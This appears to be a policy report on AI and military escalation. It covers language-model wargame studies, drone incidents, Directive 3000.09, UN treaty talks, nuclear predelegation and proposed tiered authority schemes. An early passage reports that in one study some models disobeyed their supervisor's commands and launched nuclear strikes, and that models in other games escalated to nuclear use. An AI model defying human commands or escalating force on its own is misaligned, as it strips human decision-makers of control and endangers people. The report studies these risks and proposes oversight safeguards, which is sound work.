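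Those models are long obsolete. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones and found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

Payne ran a longer contest between three models, with 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers in crises over issues such as alliances, resources and regime survival. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side learned that this was an accident.

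Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The number of times each reached the main nuclear thresholds was:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

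Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games, but only because simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. A deadline also differs from machine speed, because it marks a losing player's last chance to avoid defeat.

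The models often took advantage of an opponent's restraint. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents responded by escalating. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. When models de-escalated, they reduced the violence but never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

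A much larger study suggests that models are more cautious about using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

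The two studies' results differ partly because Payne's models had many more chances to escalate. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28% over 16 turns (1 − 0.98¹⁶). But his models used tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of their 42 appearances, or 76%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios and from facing an opponent that was also escalating, although neither study was designed to separate these causes.

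Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When the researchers asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, they got the same answer every time for just 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked such a model twice could get opposite recommendations. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

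The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that a model playing another model does not represent a government. A president has advisers who disagree, generals who may object, and a family living in a city that the other side could destroy. A president can also telephone the opponent or wait for more information, options that Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format left out. Payne gave the models a reason to press on, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.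 Every game also produced a winner, whereas in a real nuclear crisis both governments would normally accept an outcome with no winner. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The objection is a strong reason to doubt that a real crisis would unfold like Payne's games, but a weaker reason to ignore the results when judging a model that helps a staff draft options. A model that habitually proposes nuclear threats could influence even people who would never let software decide. Measuring that influence would require giving a model's advice to some experienced officials in a crisis but not to others, and comparing their decisions, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did.

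Even studies that compare machines and people working separately are rare. Max Lamparth and colleagues ran one in 2024, using a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This study is the best evidence here that machines might handle a crisis worse than people, but the models it tested are now old.

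People misread signals too, and the misreading hypothesis has to account for that. Payne compares GPT-5.2's wishful predictions to the miscalculations of European leaders before the First World War. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. CSIS suggests that software trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. That would reduce false alarms, but engineers who fear missing a real attack can set the software to raise an alarm even when the probability of attack is low. Machines can misread restraint, but it is still unknown whether they do so more often than people in comparable crises.

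### When nobody is on board

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022) uses this contrast in *Wargame of Drones* to introduce his theory of remote-controlled restraint, which holds that a government has less reason to weaken the forces that shot down its aircraft, and less anger to act on, when it loses a drone than when it loses a pilot.

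The two Russian losses differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, tested the idea with wargames, which he described in War on the Rocks. National security professionals planned a response after an American military aircraft was shot down. The scenarios were the same except that some players were told the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. Players escalated less after losing a drone. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

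The players were not acting as Iranian, Chinese or Russian commanders, and Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises the question of whether officers from rival powers would react the same way. It also reports that players sometimes preferred a crewed bomber to an uncrewed one because risking a crew showed commitment. RAND similarly found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence. The absence of a crew makes a drone's loss easier to forgive, but it may also make the drone less convincing as a deterrent.

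Iran's shooting down of an American Global Hawk drone on 20 June 2019 is the best-known real case. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American plane nearby. President Donald Trump said he had cancelled a retaliatory strike because it would have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. He also said, "We had nobody in the drone," and that a crew would have made a big difference.

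The World (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the drone had no crew. That is probably too strong, since Trump knew there was no crew when he approved the strike. But the explanation fits what happened six months later. After a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor in December 2019, the United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia within two days and killed General Qassem Soleimani the following week. Other attacks had raised tension by then, so the contractor's death was not the only difference between the two crises.

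The exposure hypothesis is about how often leaders take risks as well as how they respond to losses. In MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says that states are more willing to use drones in disputes, and less likely to retaliate when they lose them. Which effect matters more depends on the numbers. Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft has a 5% chance of leading to serious fighting, and losing a drone a 1% chance. The drones are safer overall only if the state loses fewer than about five of them for every crewed aircraft it would otherwise have lost. (The percentages are illustrative.)

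It is also uncertain how much public opinion would encourage leaders to use uncrewed forces. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a 2023 RAND dissertation, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed military intervention. But it tested one scenario in one country, and leaders may care more about avoiding casualties than the public does when surveyed about a war that has not begun.

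The evidence for restraint is about attacks on drones, and people control most of those drones remotely. When a drone kills someone, the family has little reason to be less angry because the aircraft had no pilot. In January 2024, a drone attack by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers, and the United States responded with strikes on dozens of targets in Iraq and Syria. The exposure hypothesis is therefore weak as a claim about the loss of drones but stronger as a claim about the temptation to send them. Nobody has shown which effect is larger overall.

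### The sceptical case

Sceptics argue that governments start wars for political reasons and can usually stop when they want to. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an extract from a Foreign Affairs article, says that few wars have started without policymakers' authorisation. Its examples of restraint include Kennedy's decision not to retaliate for the downing of the U-2 in 1962, and the absence of a war between Washington and Tehran after the three soldiers' deaths in 2024. Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND took a similar view in *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025).

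This is a good reply to the idea that an automated shot would make war unavoidable, but automation could still make escalation more likely. Leaders can authorise force on false information, as President Johnson did after the false alarm in the Gulf of Tonkin. In most of the cases of restraint, leaders also had hours or days to think, and automation could remove that time.

Horowitz thinks the effect of AI on the risk of nuclear war will depend mainly on how confident each state is in its second-strike forces, the weapons it could still use to retaliate after an attack. A state with well-hidden missile submarines can wait to see whether an alarm is real, but one that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first hour has a reason to automate its warning system, let local commanders launch, or fire before the attack arrives.

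The earlier rule for firing on a radar track makes the point more precise if a miss is measured by the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. Suppose launching on a false alarm causes a loss of 1,000 units. If secure submarines keep the loss from waiting down to 10, the leader should be 99% sure before launching. If the state would lose its deterrent by waiting, a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 50%. (The numbers are illustrative, and the rule ignores the moral case against launching at all.) The same false alarm is therefore much more dangerous in the state that could lose its deterrent, whether a person or a machine reports it.

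Horowitz therefore expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States. He adds that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open, so both have reasons to reject unreliable systems. Russia fits this argument less well, because it has a large arsenal but has still spoken of developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle. Horowitz suggests that Russia may rely more on its nuclear forces because its conventional forces are weak.

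AI could also make second-strike forces more vulnerable by improving the surveillance an enemy uses to find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts that it will do so reliably soon. A launcher can move after it is found and before it is hit, and underwater sensors need power and have trouble communicating. But the belief that its forces are becoming easier to find is enough to make a government consider a faster response.

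He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter. He explains persuasively why a state might automate its nuclear forces, but he says less about batteries, drones and cyber tools. Strategists have long suspected that two states with secure nuclear forces may feel freer to fight each other on a small scale, because each expects the other to stop short of nuclear war. If so, the states least likely to automate a nuclear launch could still have many conventional clashes involving automated weapons.

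## Which decisions do present rules reserve for humans?

Governments have been clearest about nuclear weapons. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will decide whether to use these weapons, but no treaty requires this. For conventional weapons, the published rules mostly cover how a weapon selects its target and whether the target is lawful. They seldom specify who must decide whether to attack when doing so could start or widen a war.

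### Nuclear use

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding and covers only that decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, goes further by promising a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise in a 2022 UN working paper, without mentioning AI.

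Suppose software reported five incoming missiles, as Soviet satellites did in 1983, and sent the report to the president without anyone checking it. The president would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires. But the American policy includes the word "informing," so it would presumably also require a person to examine the warning first.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) welcomes the Lima statement but thinks it draws attention away from a harder problem. AI in ordinary intelligence work and conventional weapons can shape what leaders believe during a nuclear crisis, and they may not know that AI was involved. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The false report about the Chinese ship is good evidence for his view, since officials apparently learned only when they looked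 again that a chatbot had helped write it.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It binds the whole department, including the armed forces, from design and testing to use in combat. Its central standard requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a human in the loop, so a battery in automatic mode may meet the standard.

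Three officials conduct the senior review of a new autonomous weapon, once before development and once before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Among other things, they must verify that:

- the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator;
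- its design and the plan for using it take account of risks to anything that is not a target;
- trained operators can understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch functions off;
- testing was realistic and strict enough for the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Another covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships, and probably includes Patriot's automatic mode. These defensive systems must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and clear controls, and commanders need senior approval to use them for another purpose. For example, they would need it to turn a battery approved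 for protecting a base into an automatic barrier along a border.

It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. That month's revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The 2023 text still appears to be in force as of December 2026. In July 2026, Tan argued that its definitions needed updating.

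### What the directive counts as an unintended engagement

One of the directive's main purposes is to reduce unintended engagements. It defines these as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations, and the definition includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The word "escalation" does not appear in the directive.

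The definition gives the following results for cases discussed earlier, treating each as though the directive had applied to it:

| Case | Would it count as an unintended engagement? |
|---|---|
| A Patriot shoots down an F/A-18 that it has classified as a missile | Yes |
| Soviet generals shoot down a U-2 against orders | Unclear, since one commander intended it and another had forbidden it |
| NATO uses cruise missiles in Bosnia, and its opponents see a major escalation | No |
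| Two hundred intended strikes on radars blind a nuclear power | No |
| Software that strikes back at a hacker disables a hospital server | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| A chatbot's false report nearly leads to an armed boarding | The directive excludes systems that are not weapons |

The directive therefore covers much accidental escalation but very little inadvertent escalation. If a weapon hits the target its crew chose, the engagement was intended, even if the opponent treats it as the start of a war.

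Directive 3000.09 also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a reconnaissance drone deep inside a rival's air defences. The Arms Control Association warns that such drones could create pressure to escalate, particularly near the rival's nuclear forces. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that it excluded cyber systems because other policies already governed them.

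The directive does give senior reviewers some room to consider escalation. The under secretary for policy is one of them, and the working group that supports them includes the Joint Staff's strategy directorate. The reviewers must also match the testing standard to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, which include war.

Taking that seriously would change the standard a great deal. In the earlier example, a wrongful shot cost 5 units by itself, and 205 if it also had a 2% chance of starting a war. To keep the expected harm the same, reviewers who counted the war would need an error rate 41 times lower. If they had previously accepted one error in 20,000 friendly flights, they would now need

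20,000 × 41 = 820,000

flights per error. Testers would need about 2.5 million flights without a mistake to show this with 95% confidence, which is far beyond any realistic trial. The reviewers would have to limit where and when the weapon could fire automatically instead. Nothing in the directive prevents them from doing so, but nothing requires them to count the war in the first place.

### American policy in 2026

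The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly a plan for adopting AI faster. It calls for AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and for contracts that let the department use a supplier's models for any lawful purpose. A lawful-use requirement is a weak safeguard against escalation, because a lawful strike can still bring another country into a war.

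That policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, The Next Web reported the following month.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would link front-line units directly with the companies that build their equipment and give those units more say over what to buy. According to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command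 should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

The command still needs legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. These plans cover buying, adapting and fielding uncrewed systems. They do not publicly specify who would authorise those systems to use force, so existing commanders presumably would.

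The new command could still make Directive 3000.09 harder to enforce. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. If front-line units alter a drone's software every week, someone will have to decide each time whether the change is substantial, and officials who want to move quickly will have a reason to say it is not.

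### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general, including the decision support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Under it, senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, but it does not specify which official should approve an act that might widen a war. It is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

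Sources disagree about whether the declaration covers nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association wrote in 2024 that the declaration recommends keeping humans in the loop for nuclear decisions. Shanahan quotes such a clause from the original draft but says the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. He is probably right, since he compared the two versions.

Talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting possible rules. The standard in the group's provisional draft, *Rolling text* (December 2025), is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the draft, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command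 and make sure people can deactivate them in time. They should also limit which types of target a weapon can engage by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times.

The draft limits engagements to keep a weapon's effects predictable enough to comply with humanitarian law, which protects civilians and soldiers in war. The limit might also help control escalation by stopping a drone swarm from turning a small raid into a campaign, but the draft does not mention escalation. Humanitarian law governs how armed forces fight and largely leaves the decision to start or widen a war to other rules. A strike on an early-warning radar might comply with the whole draft and still convince a nuclear power that it was about to lose its deterrent.

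Support for a new treaty grew during 2026. More than 40 states backed negotiations based on the draft at the start of the experts' March session, and more than 70 did by the end of the week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. By the existing treaty's review conference in November, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

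The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, because its decisions require consensus and the United States and Russia objected. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account from a pro-treaty newsletter, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

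The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. This goes slightly further than the experts' previous task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The Swiss president of the conference called the change a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Either the United States or Russia can still block the result.

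### China, Russia and Britain

China told the UN in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined these narrowly, as weapons that are lethal and indiscriminate, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, and learn in ways that people did not expect. A battery that its crew can switch off would fall outside this definition. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China urged states to avoid strategic miscalculation, an unusual mention of escalation. The paper does not specify who in China would make the decisions, and little is public about what the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, delegates to local commanders.

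Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Its conditions for possible nuclear use include reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched in large numbers and are crossing the Russian border. A large automated drone attack could therefore come close to meeting that condition even if every drone carried a conventional warhead.

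Britain's 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It also commits Britain to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, which is a stricter requirement than human control alone because a military officer could meet the latter.

| Text | What it covers | Whom it binds | Does it mention escalation? |
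|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The US Department of Defense | No |
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | Informing and executing a president's nuclear decision | US officials, until a president changes it | Not in the promise of a human in the loop |
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody legally | Not in the agreed principle |
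| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI in general | Nobody legally | No |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No |
| China's paper, 2021 | Military AI in general | Nobody legally | Yes, as a general danger |
| Britain's policy, 2022 | Military AI, including weapons | The Ministry of Defence | Not in the promises described above |

### Does command responsibility already fill the gap?

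Many officers would deny that there is a gap. A commander answers for what a unit does, whatever equipment it uses, and rules of engagement already impose political limits on the crew. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow those rules. If a president wants to avoid provoking a particular country, the rules can forbid specific acts near its border, in far more detail than a permanent policy could. Rules of engagement are often secret, so the gap may be smaller than the published texts suggest.

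Some procedures do keep conventional decisions at a high level. American targeting doctrine requires commanders to refer planned strikes to the secretary of defense or the president if the likely civilian harm or political effects are serious enough. Kennedy's contingency plan of October 1962 named the people who could order retaliation for the loss of a U-2. A government can therefore reserve a dangerous decision without a special rule about machines, as long as someone foresees the danger.

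The argument is much weaker when nobody has time to refer the decision upwards. A crew that believes it is under attack can usually fire in self-defence, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. The chain of command then determines who must answer for the shot afterwards. This may make commanders more careful, but it did not give the Patriot crew the flight plan or the extra minute it needed.

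Command responsibility in the legal sense is narrower still. It makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about. Destroying a lawful target is not a crime, even if it brings a third country into the war.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when the danger comes from many acts together. Suppose ten commanders each destroy 20 radars, and each can justify every strike under their orders. The theatre commander is responsible for the whole campaign, but may not know that the 200 radars included most of a nuclear power's early-warning network unless a staff member is assigned to check.

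## How could tactical and strategic decisions be kept apart?

A theatre commander can assign a staff officer to check whether any radars on a target list warn a nuclear power of attack. That officer still needs to know which strikes to refer upwards, to whom, and what to do if nobody answers. The United States has been writing such rules for nuclear weapons since the 1950s.

### The always/never dilemma

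A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever its leader legitimately orders their use, even after a surprise attack on the capital. It also wants them never to explode by accident or on unauthorized orders. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps achieve one goal tends to undermine the other.

Giving lower ranks the authority to use nuclear weapons makes a country harder to disarm by surprise, but also makes it more likely that a confused officer will fire (Feaver 2017, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Permissive action links, which keep a warhead inert until someone enters a code, have the opposite effect. They stop a thief or a rogue crew, but could also stop a loyal crew that has lost contact with whoever holds the code.

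Air defence poses the same dilemma on a smaller scale. When the US Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire in 2003, it ensured that the system would never fire by mistake, but gave up the assurance that it would always fire when needed.

### Eisenhower's orders in advance

A Soviet attack in the 1950s might have killed President Dwight Eisenhower, or cut him off from his forces, before he could respond. In May 1957 he authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval in certain emergencies, an arrangement known as predelegation. Officials took until late 1959 to produce detailed instructions. Eisenhower wrote parts of them himself and, as Burr (2001) recounts, kept tightening the wording so that no commander could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

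Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept essentially the same rules. The National Security Archive describes a summary of them that Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1964:

| Emergency | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threaten the United States from the upper atmosphere or the high seas | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting the president |
| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas | Make every effort to reach the president. If that fails, or to avert a catastrophic defeat, use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against Soviet territory |
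| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Make every effort to reach the president. If that fails, the head of Strategic Air Command orders an attack on Soviet territory |

Commanders had the most freedom where the target was military and far from cities. Eisenhower considered such uses "a very much less serious matter".

The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor, and it did not cover minor clashes. Eisenhower expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. He did not want them to pass the authority down, for example to the general commanding an army in Europe, without his specific approval.

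The middle row was the weakest part of the scheme. A commander in Europe could decide for himself that he faced a catastrophic defeat, even if the attack on him was not nuclear. An American general could therefore have used nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional Soviet breakthrough in West Germany. The rule protected Soviet territory from automatic attack, but the general would still have crossed the line between conventional and nuclear war, which Kahn thought was the clearest of all.

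Predelegation also depended heavily on the commanders' integrity. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that predelegation had to work when nobody could check with Washington. A commander who held the authority could therefore give an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone below. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The declassified instructions do not list bombers massing on a runway among the attacks they cover.

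Voters did not know about this. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, and he did not correct the record when Bundy advised him to.

The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the arrangements in 1976. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The public does not know whether any remain. No commander is known to have used the authority, even during the Cuban missile crisis. That is some evidence that senior officers respected the limits, but no Soviet attack ever tested them.

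### What a tier scheme contains

A tier scheme applies the same approach to conventional and cyber forces. It assigns each decision to a level of authority according to what the decision could lead to:

| Tier | Examples | Who decides | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an attack already under way | Intercepting a missile, blocking hostile traffic | The system, within settings a commander has approved | Continue |
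| Using force against people or another state's property | Shooting down an aircraft, disabling a foreign server | A named commander | Hold, except in self-defence |
| Acts that could start or widen a war | Striking the airbase an aircraft came from, or an early-warning radar | Political leaders | Do not act |

Sorting decisions by level of command, rather than by consequence, can leave a decision with strategic consequences at the tactical level. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes separate AI permissions for tactical, operational and strategic use. At the tactical level, the AI may only issue alerts and suggestions, and a person must control any effect on weapons. At the strategic level, general officers and the defence ministry make the decisions. These rules keep machines from firing,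 but they don't require a ship's captain to refer a decision to shoot down a rival's aircraft to the ministry, because the captain is acting at the tactical level.

Automatic fire needs limits on place, time and type of target. For example, a captain might allow it for six hours, within 40 kilometres of the ship, against objects flying faster than 600 metres a second. After six hours, the ship would require approval again, so nobody would have to remember to change the setting after a ceasefire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which draws on Australian law, proposes enforcing such limits in software. Each commander who delegates authority would issue a digital credential within a fixed ceiling, so authority would narrow at each step down the chain of command.

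The scheme also has to name the conditions that send a decision upwards. The cases in earlier sections suggest several:

- The act would be the first of its kind in the conflict, as NATO's use of cruise missiles was in Bosnia in 1995.
- The target is in a country outside the fighting, like the hospital server in the cyber example.
- The target may also serve nuclear forces.
- The campaign has passed a set total, such as 20 radars in a week.
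- The case for acting rests on an AI-written report that nobody has checked against its sources.

Headquarters would have to keep the running total, because each commander sees only part of the campaign. A machine could monitor some of the other conditions. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to evacuate a casualty and specifies how much risk it may take and what it must report, while the vehicle handles everything else.

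Lost communications need a separate rule because an enemy can cause them. If a ship must stop all firing when it loses contact, an enemy can disarm it by jamming its radio. If the ship may instead fire at anything suspicious, jamming could start a war. The rule in the table avoids both problems by letting the ship stop incoming missiles but not attack the airbase they came from. Taking back authority once contact is restored can also be difficult. Feaver and Geers doubt that a president could easily take back predelegated authority during a fast-moving crisis.

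### A warship with 33 seconds, then 320

Suppose a warship is patrolling near a rival's coast during a crisis in which nobody has fired. Its radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres a second. It will arrive in

30,000 / 900 ≈ 33 seconds.

The crew has much less time than that to decide. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and must meet the missile at least nine kilometres out. The missile reaches that point after about 23 seconds, and the interceptor needs nine seconds to get there, so the ship must launch within about 14 seconds. If tracking and classification take six, a person has about eight seconds to approve the shot. With four missiles arriving together, that is two seconds each. (The interceptor's performance and the processing time are illustrative.)

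No decision about this missile can go to headquarters. The captain can approve the shot at a single missile, but can stop several only by having authorised automatic fire beforehand.

Now suppose the radar instead detects an unidentified aircraft 80 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 250 metres a second. It will be overhead in

80,000 / 250 = 320 seconds.

The aircraft might carry missiles, so the captain wants to decide before it comes within 30 kilometres. That leaves 200 seconds, slightly less than Captain Rogers had on the Vincennes. This is enough time to check IFF and the airline timetable, send warnings on civil and military frequencies, and ask the regional headquarters what it knows, but probably not enough to find a minister, explain the situation and get a considered answer. In 1962 General Grechko could not reach his commander during a flight that lasted more than an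 hour.

| Decision | Time available | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to intercept the missile | About 8 seconds | The captain, or the ship in automatic mode |
| Whether the aircraft is hostile | About 200 seconds | The captain, with information from headquarters |
| How much proof the captain needs before firing first at a crewed aircraft | None once it is approaching | Political leaders, before the ship sails |
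| Whether to strike the base that launched the missile or aircraft | Hours or days | Political leaders |

A government is most likely to overlook the third row. If ministers have not set the standard of proof, the captain will set it in those 200 seconds.

Speed helps to separate the two cases. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so an automatic mode limited to objects faster than 600 metres a second would not fire at a correctly tracked airliner, whatever label the software gave it. Some anti-ship missiles fly at only about 300 metres a second and would also be too slow for the automatic mode, but the same crew would have about 55 seconds to approve a shot at one approaching from 30 kilometres. A minimum speed would not guard against false tracks. The supposed ballistic missile that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 would have met any such minimum.

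### Four recent proposals

Several writers want to build limits like these into the systems. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes putting the authority to act in a separate mechanism outside the AI, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI does not control. An attacker who deceived the AI would still have to get past that mechanism. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for approval and abort if nobody gave it. It could take low-stakes, reversible actions, such as moving a sensor, without approval.

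Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy, from software that sorts data to systems that adapt and act by themselves. They want people to approve decisions at defined escalation thresholds, and they want systems to keep logs that others can audit. At the highest level, where nobody oversees the system as it acts, they rely on testing before deployment and on limits set in doctrine.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, worry mainly that a commercial supplier could change or withdraw a model an army depends on. In their design, the state owns the software that routes tasks, applies limits and records decisions, and the state can replace the supplier's model. Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to higher review, and a model's output can never trigger force directly. They also want a fallback for when a model is unavailable, since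 shutting a system down may be safer than letting it carry on but leaves the army without a tool it needs.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't wait that long would be exempt. ARI argues that people can understand almost nothing about a situation in under three seconds, and that extra time helps little after about seven.

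| Proposal | What it sends to a person | What happens without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Modern War Institute | High-stakes actions, or any action when the system's inputs look unreliable | The system aborts |
| Annett and Giordano | Decisions at escalation thresholds | Not specified |
| Wei and Shu | Ambiguous or high-consequence cases | No force |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lethal engagements, apart from waivers and exemptions | Probably no force |

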